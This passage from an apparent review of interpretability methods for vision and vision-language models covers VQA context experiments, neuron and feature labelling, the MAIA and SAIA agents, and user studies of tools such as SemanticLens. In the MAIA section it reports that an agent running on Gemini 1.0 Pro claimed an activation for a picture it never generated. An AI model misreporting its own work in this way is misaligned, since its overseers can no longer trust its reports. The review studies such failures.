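Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Why context matters in VQA and Reasoning*, used the tool to write 100 yes/no questions that can only be answered from a picture. Each question comes with the picture, a copy with helpful labels written on it, a helpful text and a misleading text. The team gave different combinations of these to three versions of LLaVA and to PaliGemma, a smaller model from Google. With a black square instead of the picture, the models answered at chance level. Helpful text raised their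 accuracy. Misleading text lowered it sharply, and LLaVA's accuracy fell to about its level without any picture. Text can therefore override a picture that contains the answer, as it did with the garbage truck. Labels on the picture did not change accuracy.

To measure uncertainty, the team sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy:

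$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$

In this formula, $p_c$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning *c*. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If "yes" has 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33, and if every answer means the same, it is 0. PaliGemma had very low entropy even when it was wrong, and adding text, whether helpful or misleading, made it more certain. A user who asked it the same question several times and got consistent answers could easily assume they were correct.

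The models' written reasons were no better a guide. GPT-4o rated these reasons from 0 to 10. It gave high ratings when the only image was a black square, because the models sensibly wrote that they had no image information. Adding the real picture made the answers more accurate but lowered the ratings of the reasons. These experiments measured the models' behaviour and did not involve users of the tool.

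### Whether attention explains the answer

Attention multiplies each patch's value vector by a weight and adds the results, so a patch's contribution depends on both the weight and the vector. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 contributes 0.3. A heatmap of the weights would show the first patch as six times as important, although the second contributes five times as much. Later layers may also make little use of either contribution.

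Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, initially for models that process only text. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith also questioned whether high weights indicate importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still provide an explanation, even if it is not the only possible one. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), Lin, Basu and colleagues advise against equating attention with explanation but consider it useful for diagnosing errors and forming hypotheses.

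Experiments by Amara and colleagues support this caution. When they changed LLaVA's instructions to put more emphasis on the accompanying text, accuracy rose if the text was helpful and fell if it was misleading. The text therefore had more influence, yet its share of the attention did not increase. The image received the most attention in every combination, even when misleading text reduced LLaVA's accuracy to chance. One reason may be that the team summed the scores of all the tokens in each input, and an image has hundreds of patches while a short text has far fewer tokens.

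Relevancy maps partly answer the objection because they use gradients, so a large attention weight with no effect on the word gets a low score. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and removing a whole patch may have a different effect. Unlike raw attention, the causal graph can separate direct from indirect associations. However, it uses only attention from the last layer, where patches no longer represent single locations. The graph predicts which patches would change the answer if masked, but Ben Melech Stan and colleagues do not report masking them to check. A user could mask them with the tool's image editor. Other systems let users edit the attention map itself.

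### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined what LLaVA's 352,256 neurons respond to, whereas the tools above trace a word back to the input. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through the model, kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most, and rescaled the activations to a range of 0 to 10. An example counts as visually active if more than four image patches exceed 2, and as textually active if more than two text tokens exceed 3. If 45 of a neuron's 50 examples are only visually active, they give the neuron a 90% probability of being visual.

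By this measure, 5.4% of the neurons had a probability above 80% of being visual, 14.2% of being text neurons and 5.5% of being multimodal, meaning they respond to both images and text. Another 5.7% responded weakly to everything, and the remaining 69% or so had no clear type. One multimodal neuron responded to doughnuts in a picture and to the word, and another to moving zebras and to words such as "walking" and "running". The clearest visual and text neurons were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal ones in the late layers.

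Xu and colleagues also automated the descriptions. They gave GPT-4o five of a neuron's top examples, with the pictures darkened except where the neuron was active, and it summarised in a sentence what the neuron detects. Darkening the pictures can change the description. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "indoor settings or rooms" when given the full pictures, but to lamps when given the darkened ones.

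To test a description, a second program predicts the neuron's activations from it. For pictures, a segmentation model searches for whatever the description mentions and assigns 1 to the patches it finds and 0 to the rest. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *x* and the real ones *y*:

$r = \dfrac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$

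If four patches have real activations of 8, 6, 0 and 0, a prediction of 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 0.98. A prediction of 1, 0, 1, 0, which finds only one of the two active patches and wrongly includes an inactive one, scores 0.14.

The average scores were 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal ones, even though the team had selected neurons of a clear type. When GPT-4o worked from random examples instead of top ones, the score for visual neurons was still 0.140. So these descriptions predict little of what the neurons do, although limiting predictions to 0 or 1 probably lowers the scores for pictures somewhat. The test pictures also came from each neuron's top 20 examples, so a neuron described as detecting lamps could fail to respond to most lamps in ordinary pictures without this lowering its score.

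*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) switches on one sparse autoencoder feature in the image encoder while the model receives an empty image, then asks the model what it sees. The answer shows what the feature causes the model to report, which may differ from what activates the feature in real photographs. Larger language models gave better descriptions.

### MAIA and its experiments on neurons

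All these tools offer a fixed set of analyses. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which instead lets the user ask a question in ordinary language, such as what a certain neuron detects or when a classifier fails to recognise labradors. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, then plans experiments, writes them as short Python programs, examines the results and continues until it can report an answer.

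MAIA's programs can call several tools. One returns the 15 images in a large collection that most activate a neuron, with the active regions highlighted. Another generates pictures from a text prompt, and a third edits a picture according to an instruction. A separate copy of GPT-4V, with no access to MAIA's current hypotheses, can describe the highlighted regions, which should reduce the risk of confirmation bias. A log stores the results for later steps.

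MAIA usually starts a run by listing hypotheses based on the 15 top images. In one published run, it then generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to check whether the neuron responds to the tie or to its wearer. Replacing the tie in an image with a plain shirt tests the same idea without changing the rest of the picture, if the editing tool works properly. MAIA revises its list after each experiment and finishes with a description and a short label.

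Rott Shaham and colleagues scored these labels by how well they predict activations. One copy of GPT-4 writes prompts for images that should activate the neuron and for neutral ones. A second copy uses only the label to choose the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. An image generator then makes pictures from the chosen prompts, and the score is based on the neuron's measured activations on them. The researchers also scored labels from MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, two older programs that label neurons without running experiments, and from eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. The table shows the average activation on the pictures that should activate the neuron.

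| Model containing the neurons | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on all three models and came close to the researchers' labels on two. But they clearly beat CLIP-Dissect's only on DINO. On the other two models, CLIP-Dissect's labels produced a slightly larger gap between activating and neutral pictures (2.23 against 2.17 for ResNet-152, and 1.81 against 1.66 for CLIP). For many neurons, MAIA's experiments may therefore add little to labels that take less computation.

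They were more useful for a practical problem. The team trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background. In the test pictures the backgrounds were switched, and the classifier was right 73.1% of the time. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last layer and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new final step that used only these neurons reached 83.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 78.6% with 23 neurons chosen from MILAN's descriptions, and 75.7% with 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method reached 86.5%, better than MAIA, when it had pictures with balanced backgrounds, so MAIA is most useful when such pictures aren't available.

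Some of MAIA's errors came from its tools. The editing program sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. Replacing the image generator with a newer one raised the scores for ResNet-152 and CLIP but slightly lowered the score for DINO. Other errors came from MAIA's reasoning. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any real photograph had, then based an overly specific label on that one picture without testing further. When Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro replaced GPT-4V, the agent reported an activation for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise MAIA. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what an agent could do today.

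### Later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor, and adds a check on the agent's own conclusions. Its agent, SAIA, investigates which attributes a model depends on to recognise an object. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. It then generated images of teddy bears inside and outside such settings and compared the detector's scores. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis and started another round.

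The team built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach in the background. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and better than those of the best of ten such agents. This measure favours SAIA, because SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass a very similar test. When GPT-4 compared the conclusions with the true dependencies, it preferred SAIA's only about 60% of the time. The difference was clearer for detectors that needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of five cases, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases, possibly because it stopped after finding the first.

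SAIA also examined widely used models and found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 depends on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Anyone can test such findings on new photographs to see whether they hold outside generated pictures.

Research on language models gives reason for caution in scoring such agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had an agent explain parts of language models that human researchers had already analysed. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised at least one published analysis and could guess others from superficial clues. Choosing its own experiments also gave the agent no consistent advantage over a single pass through a fixed set of results. The published explanations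 were not always reliable either. One component that was supposed to attend to the previous word gave it the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. However, *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that its multi-agent system improved on single-pass explanations.

A more modest use for an agent is to propose feature names that a person then checks. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder to the few dozen needed for a particular classification task. With so few features, it is practical to test each name with generated or edited pictures, and a person can review them all. The reviewer can also catch a correctly named feature that the classifier shouldn't rely on, such as a background that happens to appear with one class.

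### What people could do with MAIA's descriptions

MAIA appears to be the only one of these tools whose builders tested its output with people. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to respond to known concepts, then had crowd workers compare descriptions of them. The workers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the researchers' 53% of the time.

A second experiment tested whether the descriptions help people predict what a neuron does. Participants read a description and chose among four sets of four photographs. One set strongly activated the neuron and the other three were random, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose the right set.

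| Model containing the neurons | MILAN's description | MAIA's description | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's for all three models, but the researchers' descriptions were even more useful, by almost 14 percentage points for DINO. The task was fairly easy, because a vague description such as "animals" may be enough to distinguish photographs of dogs from random ones. The participants read finished descriptions, so they didn't ask MAIA their own questions or have to notice when one of its answers was wrong.

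## Experiments on whether people can read neurons and features

Most tools that display neurons give users only pictures, whereas the people who tested MAIA's descriptions had words to work from. Users select a neuron, look at the images that activate it most, and decide for themselves what it detects. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, and whether different units, pictures or labels make it easier.

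### Choosing which image activates a neuron

Many of these experiments use a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. The right side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a neuron, and the left side shows nine that activate it least. Participants see two new images in the middle and have to pick the one that strongly activates the neuron. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The task is easy when the images on the right have something obvious in common, such as stripes, and hard when they don't.

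If people recognise the pattern in a share *k* of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 80% therefore corresponds to recognising the pattern in only 60% of trials.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used such a task to compare nine models, with 80 units from each. Larger models and training sets did not make the units easier to read.

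### Single neurons and learned features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to read however good the display is. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a study whose journal version appeared in 2026, tested whether people do better with features that combine several neurons. They used dictionary learning, the family of methods to which sparse autoencoders belong. Their version takes a table of activations *A*, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

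$A \approx Z D^{\top}$

Each column of *D* is one feature, a fixed mixture of neurons, and *Z* records how strongly each feature is present in each image. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the method should find one feature for cats and another for cars.

The team paired each neuron with a feature to make the comparison fair. They started with 80 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and for each one took the 300 images that activated it most. They learned ten features from the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these images and kept the feature that was most often the strongest. A gradient-based calculation indicated that the features influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the neurons did.

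The team recruited 481 people online for three experiments and analysed the 392 who passed the quality checks. Each person did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with features. In the first experiment, if the images on the left showed monkeys and those on the right did not, a participant could reject a new image of a monkey without knowing what activates the unit. To address this flaw in the other two experiments, the team chose left-hand images from the same or related categories as the right-hand ones.

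| Network | Left-hand images | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Features were easier to read than neurons in every experiment, and their advantage grew with depth. Accuracy with features rose towards the later layers of both networks (the correlation with depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while accuracy with neurons showed no reliable trend (0.09 and 0.24). ResNet50's 80 units came from 43 layers, about two per layer, which is too few to identify the layer at which features become worthwhile.

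An interface that lets users click on units should therefore offer learned features, especially for late layers such as the one in which Lu and Perer's mammography tool searches for neurons. The gain is moderate; by the formula above, people recognised the pattern in about 70% of trials with ResNet50's features and 52% with its neurons. A tool would normally learn features for a whole layer at once, but Colin and colleagues learned them around one neuron's images and leave the whole-layer case to future work. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found a similar advantage in an older network, AlexNet, where mixtures of neurons called principal components were significantly more interpretable than single neurons.

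Testing features instead of neurons can also change which model looks more readable. With matched categories, people read ResNet50's features better than VGG16's, but read the two networks' neurons about equally well.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, measured how well people can do the original task by ruling out the wrong image. The team replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported a higher score for ResNet-50 (83%) than for the transformer (80%), but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points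 compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The team then designed two tasks that did not involve ruling out a wrong image. In both, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a sparse autoencoder feature, a heatmap for each image, and a generated picture of the feature. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

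To score a click, the team uses a heatmap of the new image. They find the percentile *p* of the value at the clicked point, which is the share of the image with lower values, and compare it with the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's average value:

$s = 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu}$ if $p < p_\mu$, and otherwise $s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$

A click on a point with the average value scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If a feature is active in one small spot, the average value might be at the 80th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75, and a click at the 40th scores 0.25.

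The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers. In the table, click scores are multiplied by 100, and agreement measures how similarly people described the same feature.

| Model | Trained on | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
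| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and the least agreement. Users of a tool can therefore be confident in a wrong reading of a feature, and asking them in a questionnaire whether they understood it would not reveal the mistake.

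Models whose features are active in small areas scored higher than models whose features spread over the image. The team also concludes that a model's performance on standard tasks is unrelated to how readable its features are, but six models are too few to establish that. One correlation was −0.77 but still not statistically significant, so better models may well have less readable features.

### Generated pictures of what a neuron detects

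A photograph contains much that is irrelevant to a neuron, so tools such as OpenAI's Microscope also show generated pictures. The usual method changes an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and often produces one pattern repeated all over the picture. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead makes the picture's activations resemble those of real images. For each neuron in a few selected layers, it sorts the activations at all locations, both in the generated picture and in reference photographs, and penalises the differences between the sorted values. If these are 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the photographs and 1, 8, 9 and 9 in the generated picture, the average squared difference is 24.75, almost entirely because the picture has too many high values.

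When the target is a neuron inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to that neuron. The picture for a neuron that detects ears should then leave out the grass behind an animal.

In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures generated by VITAL and older methods matched a class name, and how well pictures generated for inner neurons matched image crops that strongly activate those neurons. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than those of the older methods. These ratings only show that a picture fits an answer people have already been given.

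The participants also wrote down what a picture showed without knowing the class, which is closer to what a tool's user has to do. The median similarity between their words and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But these pictures showed whole classes, such as dog breeds, so the result does not show that people can name what an inner neuron detects. The three tasks also compared VITAL only with other generated pictures. Borowski and colleagues found that strongly activating photographs help people more than generated pictures do, and it is not known whether this also holds for VITAL's pictures.

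### Why the strongest images are not enough

A label such as "dog" saves users the work of interpreting pictures, if the label is right. Studies have usually checked this by asking people whether the label fits the images that activate the neuron most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this test measures only recall, the share of activating images that the label fits. It leaves out weaker activations and images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

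Recall can favor a label that is too broad. For example, a neuron for black dogs might activate on ten of 1,000 images. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it fits all ten, even though it also fits 390 other images. The label "black dog" fits only three other images, but its recall is 90% because it fits nine of the ten. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use the correlation between label and activation across all images, which is 0.12 for "animal" and 0.82 for "black dog" if the neuron is either fully active or inactive.

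To measure the correlation exactly, people would have to check every image for the concept. With 50,000 images, three raters per image and 0.4 cents per rating, checking one label costs 600 dollars. A random sample is cheaper, but most concepts are rare, so a small sample may contain no examples. The team uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images fit the label. They are most likely to sample images that probably fit the label and also strongly activate the neuron. To avoid bias, they weight each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be selected counts a twentieth as much. The method reduces the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy about 30-fold.

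Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters both report it in a particular image, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is really there:

$\dfrac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$

If SigLIP's estimated probability for that image had been 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%. Starting from SigLIP's estimates cuts the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. Together, the two savings reduce the study's estimated cost about 150-fold, from $108,000 to $720. The $720 paid for two ratings of 90 images for each of 1,000 labels. Five methods had each generated one label for each of 100 neurons in each of two models.

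Linear Explanations scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.195, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.160. MAIA scored 0.125, about the same as the remaining two methods. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this study it could use only one concept. The team thinks it scored highest because it fits labels to the whole range of activations, whereas methods based on language models use only the images that activate the neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

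SigLIP helped to write the winning labels, choose the images and interpret the ratings, which could have favoured Linear Explanations. But Linear Explanations still came first when the team left SigLIP out of the interpretation, with a correlation of 0.178 against the runner-up's 0.158 for ResNet-50, and 0.151 against 0.123 for a transformer. These correlations are low, so a tool that prints a short label beside a neuron should present it as a rough guide. The study covered only neurons in late layers, and the team expects language models to do better with sparse autoencoder features, which should each have a single meaning.

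### A small test of sparse autoencoder features

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested people on sparse autoencoder features, mainly to validate an automatic score. For this score, LLaVA captions each of 16 squares of a photograph. Google's language model Gemma names the feature's concept from the captions for five strongly activating photographs and the feature's activation in each square. Gemma then predicts the activations in other photographs from their captions, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

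People did the same task with the photographs themselves. For each of two features, they saw five bird photographs with every square marked low, medium or high, and wrote down what the feature seemed to detect. They then predicted the marks for the squares of ten new photographs. Most recognised that one feature responded to branches and the other to water, but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, against 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. So people can recognise what a feature detects and still misjudge where, or how strongly, it will be active.

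The study began with 21 people, but the team removed five whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague. Some of the five may have been unable to read the features, so the results for the remaining 16 probably make the features look more readable than they are. The two features were also unusually easy ones from a set of 12,288. Gemma's average score for 200 features from the same autoencoder was 0.35, although on a finer scale. The survey took 25 minutes on average, even with only two features.

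Gemma tended to score well on the same photographs as people did, with a correlation of 0.62. However, the estimate comes from 14 photographs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong. That is too uncertain to justify using the automatic score in place of people.

### Writing and checking labels automatically

People can't label thousands of features by hand, so researchers increasingly have models write the labels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compares labels that a model writes when a feature is steered on a blank image with labels that the same model writes after seeing the five photographs that activate the feature most. An image generator then draws the concept each label describes, and the label's score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random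 photograph does. A useless label scores about 0.5. For features of Gemma 3's image encoder, steering scored 0.68, photographs with the active regions highlighted scored 0.79, and a combination of the two scored 0.84.

Steering does worse on its own, but because it uses a blank image, it avoids naming objects that merely appear alongside what a feature detects. If most photographs that activate a feature for branches also contain birds, a model that looks at them may write "bird perched on a branch". The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active areas. For 125 of them, the label from highlighted photographs named an animal where steering had named a background. The error is probably less common among other features. Labels from photographs were also better on average when they resembled the labels from steering,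 so a tool could warn users when the two disagree.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test every label before they accept it. They skip neurons whose highest activations hardly exceed their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they group the images that activate it most strongly by similarity and use CLIP to choose labels for each group from a fixed list. They then use an image generator to make pictures of each label and measure the share that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron, this share was 98% for "curly dense coat" but only 26% for "small round beards", so the second label was probably wrong.

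The average rate for ResNet-50 was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. But the team calculates its average after discarding labels that score below the initial average. For example, if four labels had rates of 90, 80, 40 and 30%, their average would be 60%, and dropping the lower two would raise it to 85% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the method reached 73%, which is a fairer comparison with 58%. Neither this paper nor the one on steering tested its labels with people.

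Even a correct label for a feature does little to help people judge an output if the feature did not influence that output. Ji and colleagues switched off a neuron that responds to cats' eyes and found that accuracy fell mainly for cats and related animals, so the network clearly used that neuron. The participants in the experiments above had no information about such effects, and none of them had to decide whether a model's output was right. To do that, they would have had to find the relevant feature among thousands and judge whether the model should rely on it. Buçinca and colleagues also found, using photographs of food, that success at predicting a model's behaviour does not guarantee better decisions.

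## Observation and interviews: how people work with the tools

Several teams have watched people investigate a model's output for themselves, rather than interpret a feature the researchers had picked. The groups were small, and the participants mostly talked while they worked. Talking may have made them think harder than usual, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected had happened in their food experiment.

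### Switching off features in SemanticLens

SemanticLens, a web tool from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany, lets users inspect what a model's neurons represent, using CLIP to interpret them automatically. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues introduced it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). A follow-up, *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025), measured how much each sparse autoencoder feature of CLIP contributes to a given output. It found hundreds of features with a surprising role, some of which respond to words visible in the picture. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues added sliders for turning such features up or down and watched eight people use them.

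Suppose CLIP labels a picture of a female doctor "nurse". SemanticLens ranks the features by their attribution, which is the activation multiplied by a gradient:

$R_j = a_j \, \dfrac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature *j*, *y* is CLIP's score for "nurse", and the fraction is the gradient, which measures how fast the score rises as the activation rises. In one example from the paper, a feature for "woman" has an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1, so the gradient is about 2.2. If the score kept changing at that rate, removing the feature would lower it by 7.1. The attribution is only an estimate of the effect of removing the feature, because the rate may change as the activation falls to zero.

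To check the estimate, the user sets a slider *m* between −1 and 1, and the tool runs CLIP again with a new activation:

$a_j' = a_j(1 + m_j)$

For the "woman" feature, a setting of −1 reduces the activation from 3.3 to 0, −0.5 halves it to 1.65, and 1 doubles it to 6.6. Because the rule multiplies the activation, a feature at 0 stays at 0 at every slider setting. Users can therefore remove or strengthen features that CLIP has detected, but they can't test what would happen if it detected others.

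Each feature comes with the pictures that activate it most and an automatic text label. To score each candidate label, the tool averages the embeddings of those pictures, measures how similar the average is to the label's embedding, and subtracts the average's similarity to an empty text. Seven of the eight participants valued the example pictures, but four criticised the labels as confusing. The criticism fits the low correlations between labels and activations that Oikarinen and colleagues measured.

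Labarta and colleagues recruited machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. Each session took about 40 minutes and had two debugging tasks, with two pictures each. In the first task, a word written on the picture overrode what the picture showed. For example, CLIP answered "zebra" for a banana. In the second, CLIP gave a lower-status job title when a woman replaced a man in the picture. The correct label appeared beside every picture. Participants began with only the ranking, the labels and the example pictures, and received the sliders once they had formed a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

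All eight participants corrected CLIP's output in both tasks. The table shows whether they recognised the fault, whether they found the responsible feature, and how many steering attempts they needed.

| Participant | Text task: fault recognised | Feature found | Attempts | Gender task: fault recognised | Feature found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
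| 2 | Yes | No | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 7 | No | No | 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | No | 2 |

Participants averaged 2.1 attempts in the first task and 1.5 in the second. (The paper's table lists the second average as 1.3, but its text and the individual results both give 1.5.) The gender task always came second, so practice may explain the improvement. Most participants also found that task easier.

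Participant 7 moved sliders until the output was right, without recognising that written words were the problem or identifying which feature responded to them. In three of the 16 successful corrections, the participant had not found the responsible feature. Since the correct label was on the screen, participants could keep adjusting features until CLIP's answer matched it. Labarta and colleagues see this as a sign that steering supports discovery without a prior hypothesis. It also means that a corrected output is poor evidence that the participant understood what caused the error.

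Seven participants mainly suppressed features they suspected. If the correct label returns when a feature is off, the wrong answer depended on that feature, at least for this picture. Two participants strengthened the features they wanted CLIP to use. One of them strengthened features for bananas and cities until CLIP answered "banana" and "Berlin", which shows that those features can determine the answer if they are strong enough, but doesn't explain why they hadn't done so originally. The other first suppressed text features, which reduced "zebra" from 72% to 11%, and then strengthened banana features until "banana" reached 80%. The layout may have encouraged suppression, because the tool ranks features by their contribution to the wrong answer. A second ranking for the correct answer would show users which features they could strengthen.

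Only participant 8 understood that the slider multiplies an activation. Four others thought it adjusted the model's weights, one compared it to fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and one thought it modified the model by contrast. A user who thinks the slider changes the weights might believe they have repaired the model for every later picture. Labarta and colleagues suggest explaining the slider with tooltips or animations.

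Five participants nevertheless pointed out limits of their causal claims without being asked. Three participants worried that changing one feature could disturb others, and three said that a correction for one picture might not work for others. Participant 8 wanted a global score beside the sliders so that users could weigh a local correction against its effects elsewhere. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only 10 to 15% of CLIP's sparse autoencoder features could be steered meaningfully, so the method may work less often outside prepared examples.

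The paper's main conclusion is that steering moved people from inspecting correlations to testing causes. All eight completed a causal test once they had the sliders, but they could not have done so in the first phase, which offered no way to intervene. The change in their reasons for trust is more informative. In the first phase, the two people who expressed strong trust said the explanations looked plausible. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. But steering always came second, so greater familiarity with the tool and the task could have contributed to this change, as the team acknowledges.

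The tasks were also easy. A word written across a banana is plainly visible, and one participant asked for a problem they "genuinely could not figure out on their own". Because everyone succeeded, the study cannot show whether steering works better than another tool or than simply looking at the picture. It is still unknown whether people could find a fault that leaves no visible trace, such as a dependence on texture.

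### Filtering, overlays and edits in bird explanations

SemanticLens offers one kind of control to people who know the field. Panigrahi and colleagues compared three kinds, and half of their 24 participants had little knowledge of machine learning. Half of each group were experienced birders, which made four groups of six. The team built 12 mock-ups by combining three forms of explanation (heatmaps, concepts and prototypes) with four versions of each:

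- The static version had no controls.
- Filtering added a slider that hides or shows parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays named a bird part, or marked its place in the photograph, when the user hovered over the explanation.
- Counterfactuals let the user edit the bird and see how the prediction and the explanation changed.

Everyone tried all 12, each with a different bird and in a balanced order. For each, they named the three most and three least important parts of the bird according to the explanation. The questions were meant to make people engage with the explanations, and the team reports no scores for them. At the end, participants rated and ranked the four versions.

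Participants found it significantly easier to connect the explanation to the photograph with overlays than with any other version. They also preferred overlays to static explanations and counterfactuals, and ranked them above static explanations for learning a new species. This is a fairly modest success for interaction, since hovering only reveals a name or location that a good static label could also have shown. The advantage of hovering is that the label stays hidden until someone wants it. One participant said that overlays contain more information but it "doesn't feel like more information".

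The results for filtering are harder to interpret. Filtering is meant to reduce overload, and 12 people said it made explanations less overwhelming. Yet participants agreed more strongly that there was "too much information" with filtering than with the static version. Four of them explained that filtering gave more information but not an overwhelming amount, so some people may have rated how much information there was, rather than whether it was too much. In the heatmap version, the slider also replaced the colour scale with a plain mask, so it is hard to separate the effect of the slider from that of the new design.

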